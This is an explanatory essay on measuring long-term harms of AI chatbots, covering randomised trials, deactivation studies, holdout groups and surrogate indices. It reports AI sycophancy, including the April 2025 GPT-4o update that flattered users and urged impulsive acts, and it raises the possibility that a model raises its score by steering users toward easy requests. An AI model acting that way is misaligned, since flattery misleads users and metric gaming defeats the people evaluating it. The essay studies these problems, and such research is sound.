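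Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy in the same way in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters, many of which involved a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. Its members spent just as much time with other people, so a count of social contacts would not have shown this difference. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. The trial found no effect on intellectual humility,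 the willingness to accept that one may be wrong.

The drop in satisfaction needs replication. The team had preregistered it as an exploratory rather than main outcome, and with about 340 people in each group, 0.20 is close to the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave open whether such effects would grow or level off over months or years.

Longer trials would answer that question, but they are hard to run. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists practical obstacles, including recruiting and retaining participants, the burden of frequent check-ins, and systems that need bug fixes and updates during the study. Changes to the system are a particular problem with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues kept their chatbot constant by using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024, which was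 already 14 months old when their experiments began. A two-year trial that did the same would produce results about a chatbot that few people still used, but letting the chatbot update would make it hard to tell which version had caused an effect.

Participants in any trial also know they are being observed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may use a chatbot differently from people who open it for their own reasons. Someone who is assigned a topic and a time may never bring up personal matters, such as her brother.

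### Following users without intervening

Companies can follow people for longer in ordinary use, because they already hold the records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's companion analysis to the MIT trial. Automated classifiers looked for emotional content in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, so no employee had to read them. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most of the users studied had fairly neutral or practical conversations, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. The average across all users could therefore stay flat while this small group got worse.

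Selecting heavy users makes trends harder to interpret. A person entered the group by being among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. People selected on an unusually heavy day will tend to use the product less afterwards, regardless of how it affects them.

Public posts can show how people wrote before they started using an AI companion. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected each user's posts from the year before and the year after that user's first activity in a Replika forum. They also found similar Reddit users who discussed general chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. To estimate Replika's effect, they subtracted the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. Replika users came to write more about grief and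 other people, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

This subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups, but not the effect of events that happen around the time people start. A man may install Replika because his wife has died, and he would have written more about grief and loneliness even if he had not installed it. The starting date is also uncertain, since people may use the app for months before they post about it. Such a panel can cover two years of a person's life and help researchers choose which harms to test in a trial, but it does not establish what caused them.

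### Taking the chatbot away

Deactivation experiments randomly assign people who have already used a product for months or years to stop using it or carry on. Participants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected.

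During the break, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more social support (by 0.10 standard deviations) and more frequent in-person contact (by 0.18). In the daily questionnaires, they reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened as the break went on. The team found no significant effect on working time, emotional state or general well-being.

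Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may displace human contact even when people use it only for practical tasks. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would otherwise have asked an AI. People mentioned this in 7.7% of the written answers about social life. If this explanation is right, the harm would be very hard to find in conversation logs, because a request for a recipe looks harmless and the log doesn't show that the user would otherwise have phoned her mother.

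Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.30, which includes the earlier figure, so this is not clear evidence that the effect grew. There was still no significant effect on emotional state. Differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy, both 0.18, became significant only then. Zhao and colleagues think such effects may take longer than two weeks to develop, though a new study would have to confirm this.

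It is also unclear why the difference in loneliness lasted. The 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The data may have been too noisy to show a real reduction, people may have cut down on other assistants, or they may have exaggerated how much they cut down.

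#### How far to trust the result

The team planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect they found was a third of that size. Judging by the reported p-value, an estimate smaller than about 0.09 would not have been statistically significant. If the true reduction in loneliness is 0.05, any significant estimate from this study would have been too large.

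Dropout adds to the uncertainty. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. At follow-up, 442 of the original 625 people remained (76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the controls). The 14-day group had the harder task but lost fewer people, possibly because the bonus for complying was $80 for the long break and $5.71 for the short one.

About a quarter of the control group did not complete the final survey. If their loneliness had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations more than that of the controls who stayed, perhaps because they were too busy socializing in early summer to answer surveys, the control group's average improvement would have been about 0.1 larger. That would eliminate the effect, provided that the people who left the 14-day group resembled those who stayed. Eliminating the effect at follow-up would require a difference of about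 0.5. Those are large differences, and the team got similar results when it reweighted the data to allow for unequal dropout. Dropout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although it could have inflated it.

Participants also knew how long their break was. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more connected and answer accordingly, and even the number of people met was self-reported. The one-day break for controls reduces this problem but can't remove it. But a general wish to report improvement should also have raised the scores for emotional state and well-being, and it did not. Records of calls and messages would provide a check independent of participants' memories and hopes.

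#### Effects that have built up, and effects that are permanent

Suppose the chatbot with the ready verdicts weakens its users' habit of consulting friends by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After two years the loss is 0.24. A trial that gave the chatbot to new users for two weeks would have only two weeks' worth of this effect to find, or about 0.005. A two-week break among people who had used it for two years could reveal far more, depending on how quickly the habit returned:

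| Time for half the lost habit to return | Change during a two-week break (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.12 |
| 4 weeks | 0.07 |
| 6 months | 0.01 |
| Never returns | 0 |

An experiment as precise as that of Zhao and colleagues would detect a change of 0.12 about three-quarters of the time, a change of 0.07 about a third of the time, and a change of 0.01 almost never.

If people who stopped using the chatbot never resumed consulting their friends, both groups would consult friends equally little, and the comparison would give the same result as if the chatbot had done no harm. Deactivation is therefore least able to detect the slow value errors that are hardest to reverse. To find those errors, researchers need measurements from before people began using the product, or a group that never received it, such as a company's holdout group.

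One result from Zhao and colleagues is consistent with effects that build up over time. The longer participants had had a ChatGPT account, the more the break reduced their loneliness, whereas the time they spent on AI each day made no difference. But account age was not randomly assigned, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in their work, age or temperament. Repeating the experiment every year with similar groups of users would be a better test. A growing effect could point to accumulation, although changes in the chatbot might also explain it.

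Stopping AI use also differs from never having started. A worker who suddenly loses her chatbot may ask colleagues for help because she has not yet reorganised her work, and she might ask them less after three months. Her colleagues also still have their own chatbots, so the experiment shows what happens when one person stops, which may differ from what would happen if a whole office did. Even so, Zhao and colleagues expect deactivation experiments to become more important, because people who have never used AI are getting harder to find.

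### Measuring values as well as mood

The main outcomes of these trials were loneliness, social contact, well-being, attachment to the chatbot and preferences about whom to ask for advice. None of these is a general measure of values, which can change independently of loneliness and mood.

Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring a change in values when they asked people whether AI systems are actually conscious and can feel pleasure and pain. People who had used a warm version of an AI for a month believed this more strongly than those who had used a cold one, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. The shift thus seems to require repeated use, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. The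 belief could affect what people think they owe to machines, though it is not itself a value.

Lyu, Teng and their colleagues measured moral judgements in their experiments, but they used chatbots built to argue for a side. A study of slow drift would need to make the same kind of measurement over months of ordinary use.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend established questionnaires for this, including those of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. One version briefly describes people, such as someone who thinks it is important to help those around her, and asks how much the respondent resembles each one. Researchers use the answers to score ten basic values, including benevolence, tradition and self-direction. They usually subtract the respondent's average, so that the scores show which values matter most to her and not how readily she agrees with statements. Any of the trials could have added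 such a questionnaire at the start and the end.

The harder problem is sample size. To detect a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month in one of these values within five months, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group. They would need about 3,200 per group if they could adjust for starting scores that correlated at 0.7 with the final ones. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people across all their month-long conditions.

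A questionnaire about broad values could also miss important changes in how people reason. A woman may still rank benevolence first but no longer consider what she owes her brother before she asks the chatbot. To detect this, researchers could give participants a dilemma to work through without the chatbot and record which considerations they raise unprompted. That would also help with response shift, a change in a person's own standard of judgement that makes her earlier and later self-reports hard to compare.

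Some researchers hope to avoid questionnaires by having a model estimate people's psychological traits from what they write to a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations that depend on context. If a user only asks for help with spreadsheets, her conversations may not reveal her values.

### What longitudinal studies can detect, and how soon

Effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations that appear within a month of use take about two to five months to detect. The trials lasted three to seven weeks, including any follow-up, and recruitment and analysis take up the rest of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues ran all five of their studies between January and April 2026 and published the results in May.

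Effects that build up slowly take far longer to detect. If an effect grows by 0.01 standard deviations a month, a trial of new users with 340 people per group needs 21 months for it to become large enough, plus perhaps two for analysis. A deactivation study also has to wait for the effect to grow. With the precision that Zhao and colleagues achieved, and if half of the lost habit returns within two weeks, the loss would have to reach about 0.25 standard deviations, which takes 25 months. But if nobody thinks to look until the harm has been building for two years, deactivation can still give researchers an answer a few months later, without their having to start a two-year trial.

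Studies that follow the same users over time mostly cannot detect rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, researchers would have to follow 2,000 people for five years to expect a single case. If none of 2,000 participants came to serious harm in a month-long trial, the true rate could still be as high as about one person in 670 a month, at 95% confidence. Among a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people a month.

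No trial of this kind, however large or long, would detect employers, schools and families all gradually coming to treat moral questions as things to look up, because users and non-users would change together.

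## Staged rollouts and held-out control groups

AI companies can run far larger experiments than outside researchers, because they decide which version of a chatbot each user gets. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people in their month-long trial. If a company with 500 million users kept 1% of them on an old version, it could compare those 5 million people with the rest without recruiting or paying anyone.

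### How a company withholds a change

Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to give firmer moral verdicts and wants to know how this affects people. It first assigns users to groups at random. For example, Facebook assigns groups by running each new user's ID number through a hash function, which turns it into an effectively random number that determines the group. Users stay in the same group for as long as they use Facebook (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*).

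The company then releases the change in waves, perhaps to 1% of users on the first day, 10% a week later and everyone within a month, and looks for faults before each wave. Users still waiting for the change serve as a comparison group. The last wave ends this comparison, usually long before a slow harm could develop, so the company can leave a random 1% of users on the old version as a holdout. It compares them with everyone else on dates chosen in advance, such as 1, 6 and 12 months after release, because daily checks would produce many more false alarms.

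Companies most often run A/B tests, which compare two versions for a short time to decide whether to release one of them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The paper gives the usual length of an experiment as three days to three months, and cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less.

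A holdout from one feature lasts longer than a staged rollout. A company might withhold a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations from some users for a year, while giving them every other update, to find out what effect the memory has. It can also withhold all changes made in a period to measure their combined effect, including that of many small changes that seemed harmless separately. The company can't tell from that comparison which change was responsible.

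All these designs assign individuals, which works badly when people influence one another. A pupil without the chatbot still hears what her classmates learned from it. Researchers can instead assign whole schools, firms or regions. In a stepped-wedge design, every group starts without the product and receives it at a randomly chosen date, until all have it. This suits an organisation that plans to give everyone access but can't do so at once.

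### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The results of an A/B test run before the release had favoured the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

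Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the experts' impressions against the users' approval and released the update.

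OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the harm, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first, and paying users were due to follow on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

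Detection took about three days, and correction took about two. That is fast for a product that then had 500 million weekly users, but the fault was conspicuous enough that people complained almost at once. If the update had been a tenth as sycophantic, few users would probably have complained, and the A/B test might well still have favoured it.

OpenAI admitted in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer test would have covered more of that change but would also have needed a measure other than approval. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good, and considered a trial phase for volunteers. Its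 list of improvements did not include a long-term holdout.

### What long holdouts have found

Social media and streaming companies have kept some experiments running for months or years, and the later results sometimes contradicted the early ones. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects several examples from internal documents and published accounts, and Sigerson and colleagues added others. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest of these experiments, on the music service Pandora. The researchers assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups, and the group with the most adverts heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

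| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking of posts for a random group, the "minimal integrity holdout" | After one month, activity was up on most measures, with posts viewed up about 0.4% | After two years, activity was down |
| Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
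| YouTube gave "trashy" and tabloid-style videos a lower rank | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the holdout |
| Pandora varied the number of adverts | A month-long test would have found a modest effect on listening | Over 21 months, the effect was about three times as large |

In the first three cases, a company judging only by the early result would have made the wrong decision, even by its own standard of keeping people active. For example, Facebook's quality scores had pushed clickbait down the feed, so removing them at first gave people more posts to click on. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a journalist's book and give no figure for the decline. The workshop's participants regarded such reversals as rare.

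Effects can settle at different speeds even within one product. In a second Pandora experiment, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) varied the number of adverts for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, but the effect on listening took more than a year.

#### Holdouts that nobody examined for years

When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed that showed the newest posts first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of other users. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party's tweets more than the main left-wing party's. In Canada it raised the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by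 167%. When the team compared individual politicians, whose audiences may overlap, they found no link between party and the increase in reach.

No single user could have noticed this difference, because it appears only in a comparison of many feeds. Huszár and colleagues found it with only four and a half months of data from 2020. But they published the result in 2021, about five years after the holdout began, and most of that time passed without anyone running and publishing the comparison.

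Since 2013, Facebook has shown no adverts in the main feed to 0.5% of its users. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* puts this group at roughly 14.5 million people. In 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues, five of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta at the time, offered users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to deactivate their accounts for a month. They later paid a random few of those who accepted and stayed away. The median price for deactivating was $31.95 among people without adverts and $31.04 among people with them. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, or about 10%.

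Years of adverts therefore seem to have had little effect on how much people value Facebook. The adverts could still have changed what people buy or admire, since two people can put the same price on Facebook and want very different things. Researchers would have to measure those outcomes in the same two groups to find out.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

Most companies do not disclose their holdouts. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes that platforms be required to run holdouts continuously, each lasting at least 12 months, and to start a new group each year. The proposal, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, covers recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see in feeds, search results and streaming services.

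Each group would keep the product as it was at the start, except for changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, without raising engagement or revenue. The platform would track how many people in each group remained daily users, survey them about their experience, and measure broader harms or benefits such as well-being and conflict. It would have to publish the combined results but could keep the product changes secret.

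An independent auditor would check the experiments every year. Recommender systems need regular retraining, so if a company neglects the models that serve the holdout, whether by accident or on purpose, those users will get a worse product than they had at the start. The new version will then look like an improvement when it isn't one.

Moehring and colleagues hope that publication will change what companies aim for. A product team gains little from raising clicks this quarter if the company must later report that the change drove people away.

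The proposal recommends a holdout large enough to detect differences of about one percentage point. If half of users remain active after a year, the holdout needs roughly 20,000 people, assuming the group that receives the changes is far larger. Detecting the same difference among the heaviest 0.1% of users would require a representative holdout of nearly 20 million people. The proposal therefore calls for platforms to oversample heavy users, as well as minors and others at particular risk.

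With the yearly schedule, changes made late in the year get only a short comparison if each holdout lasts 12 months. Suppose each one starts in January, and a company introduces the ready verdicts in December. That year's holdout goes without them for a month, but next year's group starts with them already in place, so no unexposed group remains for comparison. If each holdout lasted 24 months and a new one still began every January, every change would get at least 12 months of comparison.

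### Applying the proposal to AI assistants

A chatbot company with user accounts could adopt most of this plan. Freezing the product may be easier for such a company, because a language model keeps working without retraining, although its knowledge goes out of date.

However, a control group kept on the old version can reveal only the effects of what changed. If the old and new versions both give verdicts too readily, comparing them won't reveal that fault. Detecting it requires a group that uses either no chatbot or a version without the fault.

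*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials in which algorithms advised human decision-makers, such as doctors. Only 51 of the trials dealt with how people's decisions change as they get used to the advice. The paper proposes a design in which some people always have the algorithm, others start or stop using it at staggered dates, and a held-out control group never has it.

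Suppose researchers test people's judgement, with these invented average scores:

- People who have never had the chatbot score 60.
- People using it for the first time score 70.
- People who have used it for a year score 64 with its help.
- People who have used it for a year and then lose it score 52.

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points. Habituation, the change from first use to long use, reduces this by 6, leaving a gain of 4. The skilling effect, the difference between people who have just lost the chatbot and people who never had it, is a loss of 8. A holdout comparing only current users with non-users would show the gain of 4 but not the loss of 8. Unlike a deactivation experiment, this design also works if the lost skill never returns.

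Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial. They note that this assumption excludes many language models, though they think the same concepts apply.

### When the model changes during the test

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. A year-long holdout would have compared one old version with five newer ones in turn. Twitter's holdout had a similar problem. Its treatment changed during the experiment, partly because the company used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking.

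One solution is to test the whole year of updates together. This is enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a company's changes leave people better or worse off, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out which update to reverse. To identify that update, the company could keep 0.1% of users on the previous version for a year each time it releases a major update. With five major updates a year, it would be running five old versions at once. Groups on consecutive versions would differ by a single update, so comparing them would isolate its effect.

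With 500 million users, each of these groups would contain 500,000 people. By the formula for comparing two groups, the company could detect a difference of 0.006 standard deviations in anything it can measure from its logs. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month would reach that size in about 17 days. The main burdens would be providing the computing capacity to run old models and keeping those models secure.

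People also change what they ask when the model changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that both write a usable routine email 90% of the time. The better model writes excellent emails more often and succeeds at 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the other. Impressed users then bring it harder work. After two rounds its overall success rate is 81%, against 87% for the weaker model, so an A/B test would favour the weaker one. A model could also raise its score by steering people towards easy requests.

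Hannah Li recommends reporting results separately for each important type of request, along with how the mix of requests changes. For slow value errors, the mix may be the most important result. If people with the new version ask it twice as many moral questions after six months, this could be an early sign of growing reliance, even if every answer is as good as before. Testing the new version on a stored set of questions would miss this because the mix is fixed.

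### When people in the holdout use other chatbots

People in a holdout group can use a rival's chatbot, which may have the same fault. Suppose a company keeps a group on a version that doesn't give ready verdicts on moral questions, but these people take 40% of their moral questions to a rival that does. The difference between the two groups is then only 60% of what the company intended. A steady drift takes 1.7 times as long to detect, or the study needs 2.8 times as many people to detect it in the same time.

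The company can ask people in both groups what else they use, or ask some of them to install a browser extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used. It can then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in exposure. If opinions differ by 0.03 standard deviations and exposure by 60 percentage points, the estimated effect of full exposure is 0.05 standard deviations. As long as the assignment affects people only through their exposure to the verdicts, this corrects the size of the estimate, but it doesn't shorten the delay.

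A company should also keep surveying people who stop using its product, since the new version may have harmed them most.

### When effects spread to the comparison group

People in Twitter's holdout still saw posts that other users had found through the algorithm. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the algorithm's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise note that their study measures the effect when one person stops seeing adverts. If everyone stopped seeing them, products, prices and the content on Facebook would change too.

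A chatbot's influence can spread to people in the holdout group. A woman in the holdout may ask her sister about a loan to their brother, and the sister may repeat what the updated chatbot told her. If this influence spreads equally to everyone, the estimated effect is zero, even though the harm to society is then greatest.

Assigning whole groups reduces this problem but requires far more people. Suppose 100 firms with 500 employees each get the chatbot and another 100 firms don't. Employees of the same firm tend to have similar opinions, and differences between firms might account for 5% of the variance. The effective sample size is then the number of employees divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per firm and *ρ* is that 5%. Here the divisor is about 26, so 50,000 employees provide only as much information as about 1,900 individually assigned people. The minimum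 detectable effect rises from 0.018 standard deviations to 0.09, and a drift of 0.01 a month takes 9 months to detect instead of 1.8. Recruiting more firms would help much more than recruiting more employees in each.

Researchers can measure spillover by varying the share of people in each town who have access to the chatbot. They might give it to nobody in some towns and to half the people in others. If people without access in the second group of towns start to differ from people in the first, the difference is the effect of living among users.

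A stepped-wedge design can also cover whole firms or towns, but the comparison ends when the last group gets access. If that happens after 12 months, researchers have no untreated group for studying effects that take two years. They can extend the comparison by delaying access for some groups, but influence that spreads through national media, or through workers who change jobs, will still reach those groups.

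### Whether it is fair to withhold a model

A holdout may deny people a more useful chatbot, or leave them exposed to a fault the company has already fixed for other users. Most people in platform holdouts never learn that they are in one, according to Moehring and colleagues. The study of Facebook's adverts did not go through an institutional review board, the kind of committee that checks university research on people.

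The main argument for holdouts is that nobody knows beforehand whether the new version is better. Any users OpenAI had held back from its April 2025 update would have been spared the update's flattery. But this argument weakens as evidence accumulates, so a company should decide in advance what result would end the holdout and move everyone to the better version.

Moehring and colleagues' exception for urgent safety changes is harder to apply to chatbots than to feeds. One round of training may improve a model's replies to suicidal users and also make it more flattering, and the company can't give the holdout group only the first change. It may be able to protect that group similarly with a separate filter or a system prompt that covers both versions of the model. If that fails, it should end the holdout and accept the loss of data.

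Asking for consent would answer part of the objection. A company could invite users to join a year-long study and then assign the volunteers at random. The comparison would still be fair, but the results might not apply to people who declined. If the control group has no chatbot at all, delaying access is easier to justify than denying it permanently, because everyone eventually gets the product.

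### Whether any AI developer has done this

No AI developer appears to have published results from a long-term holdout for an assistant, though some may run them privately. The closest public example is in marketing. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) describes an AI system that assembles and sends personalised messages to win back people who have stopped using an app. The experiment covered about 8.8 million people, with a persistent holdout of 10% who received the platform's ordinary messages instead. It mainly measured how many days people took certain actions in the app. Companies can therefore maintain a randomised comparison for an AI system at this scale, but this experiment did not test for effects on people's judgement or values.

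### How soon a holdout could give warning

If a company keeps 1% of its 500 million users on an old version, the control group has 5 million people. When one group is much larger than the other, almost all the noise comes from the smaller one, and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8/√*n* standard deviations, where *n* is the size of the smaller group. Here that is 0.00125 standard deviations, provided the company can measure the outcome from its logs.

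Measuring a change in moral opinions would require a survey, and few people answer surveys. Facebook invited about 9.6 million users to join the study of adverts, and about 53,000 (0.55%) answered the main question. At that rate, a holdout of 5 million would yield about 27,600 answers. The table assumes the same number of answers from users of the new version and includes the 200 firms for comparison.

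| What the company compares | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Delay if the drift is 0.01 a month | Delay if the drift is 0.002 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the logs of 5 million held-out users | 0.00125 | 4 days | 19 days |
| Survey answers from 27,600 people per group | 0.024 | 2.4 months | 12 months |
| Survey answers from 100 firms of 500 people per group | 0.09 | 9 months | 45 months |

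Analysis might add a month or two. If people in the holdout took 40% of their questions to a competing AI with the same fault, the 2.4 months would become 4 and the 12 months 20.

With samples this large, bias may matter more than chance. Among people who saw the survey invitation in the Facebook study, 3.1% of those without adverts completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those with adverts. If contented users were more likely to answer in one group than in the other, the groups' average answers could differ by a few hundredths of a standard deviation even if adverts had no effect. Researchers can reduce this risk by weighting the answers from each group to match the age, country and past use of the whole group.

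A holdout can also detect rare harms that a trial of 2,000 people would miss. If there is one serious case per 10,000 users a year, a holdout of 5 million would have about 500 a year, enough to detect a difference of about 13% between the old version and the new. The company would need a way to identify these cases, and often could not do so from its logs.

The platforms' experience suggests that harm which appears only as reduced use of the product takes three months to two years to detect. For outcomes that nobody thought to measure, the delay depends on when someone decides to measure them. A standing holdout group then makes it possible to get an answer quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took two weeks to collect survey responses from people who had gone without adverts for up to nine years.

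## Predicting long-run harm from short-run measurements

A holdout group can reveal a harm while it is still small, but it can't show how large the harm will become. Suppose that after a month, people using the chatbot with the ready verdicts score 0.01 standard deviations lower on a test of moral reasoning than people in the holdout. The gap might stay at 0.01, or it might grow to 0.24 in two years. Other harms may not have begun after a month, so even a holdout of 5 million people wouldn't reveal them. A company that wants to act before a harm occurs has to predict it from a surrogate, a measurement that changes sooner. In cancer trials, for example, researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, because survival data could take years to collect.

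### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into a single prediction. The method needs a new experiment and older records. In the experiment, researchers know who received the treatment (the change they are studying) and have everyone's short-run measurements, but the long-run outcome has not happened yet. The older records contain the short-run measurements and the long-run outcome, but no information about the treatment.

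Let *W* be the treatment, *S* the short-run measurements, *X* a person's characteristics before the experiment and *Y* the long-run outcome. *P* shows whether a person belongs to the experiment (*E*) or the older records (*O*). The method has three steps:

1. Use the older records to learn what outcome to expect from people with given measurements and characteristics. This expected value, *μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, *P* = *O*], is the surrogate index.
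2. Calculate the index for every participant in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average from the treated group's average. The difference is the predicted long-run effect.

If the relationships are linear, this amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's regression coefficient and adding up the results.

Random assignment ensures that the treatment really caused the short-run differences. The prediction also depends on two assumptions:

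- **Surrogacy:** *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, *P* = *E*. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once researchers know a participant's short-run measurements and characteristics, learning which version of the product she used tells them nothing more about her long-run outcome.
- **Comparability:** *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, as *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it in slightly different letters. People with the same measurements and characteristics have the same distribution of long-run outcomes in the experiment as in the older records.

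Surrogacy usually requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through things the researchers have measured. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies this requirement to price discounts, which must affect long-term retention and revenue through something the company observes earlier, such as how much content customers consume. Researchers can't check this assumption with the two sets of data alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome.

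Athey and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of results from a randomised trial. They set aside the long-run results for Riverside and predicted them from records in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With data from only the first six quarters, the prediction came close to the programme's actual long-run effect on employment. Its standard errors were also 35% smaller than those of the direct measurement, because it leaves out much of the chance variation in people's later careers.

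### When the prediction succeeds and when it gets the sign wrong

Suppose the company wants to predict how the ready verdicts will affect people's scores on a moral reasoning test two years later. The test is scored out of 100 and taken without the chatbot. The surrogate, *S*, is the number of considerations of their own that a person mentions when bringing the chatbot a moral question in the first month. In the older records, people who mention none later score 40 on average, and each additional consideration is associated with 5 more points, so the index is 40 + 5*S*.

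In the new experiment, people using the old version mention an average of 2.0 considerations, and people given ready verdicts mention 1.6. The index predicts scores of 50 and 48, a loss of 2 points. If the verdicts harm reasoning only by discouraging people from thinking of considerations, and if the 5 points per consideration measure the effect of thinking of them, the tests two years later will show the same loss, and the company will have learned of it 23 months early.

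Now suppose the company uses satisfaction, rated from 1 to 5, as its surrogate. In the older records, each extra point of satisfaction goes with 5 more points on the later test, perhaps because people liked chatbots that explained things well. This index is 30 + 5*S*, where *S* is satisfaction. People enjoy the crisp verdicts, so average satisfaction rises from 4.0 to 4.4, and the index predicts a gain of 2 points. But the verdicts also deprive people of practice, which lowers their test scores by 5 points regardless of satisfaction, so the true effect is 2 − 5 = −3 points.

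Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is correlated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The true effect on the outcome is *β*Δ*S* + *δ*, where *β* is the surrogate's coefficient, Δ*S* is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and *δ* is its effect by any other path. Surrogacy requires *δ* to be zero. The predicted effect, *β*Δ*S*, has the wrong sign when *δ* has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. A bigger experiment would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Measuring practice as well as satisfaction would solve the problem, but the company would first have to suspect that practice mattered.

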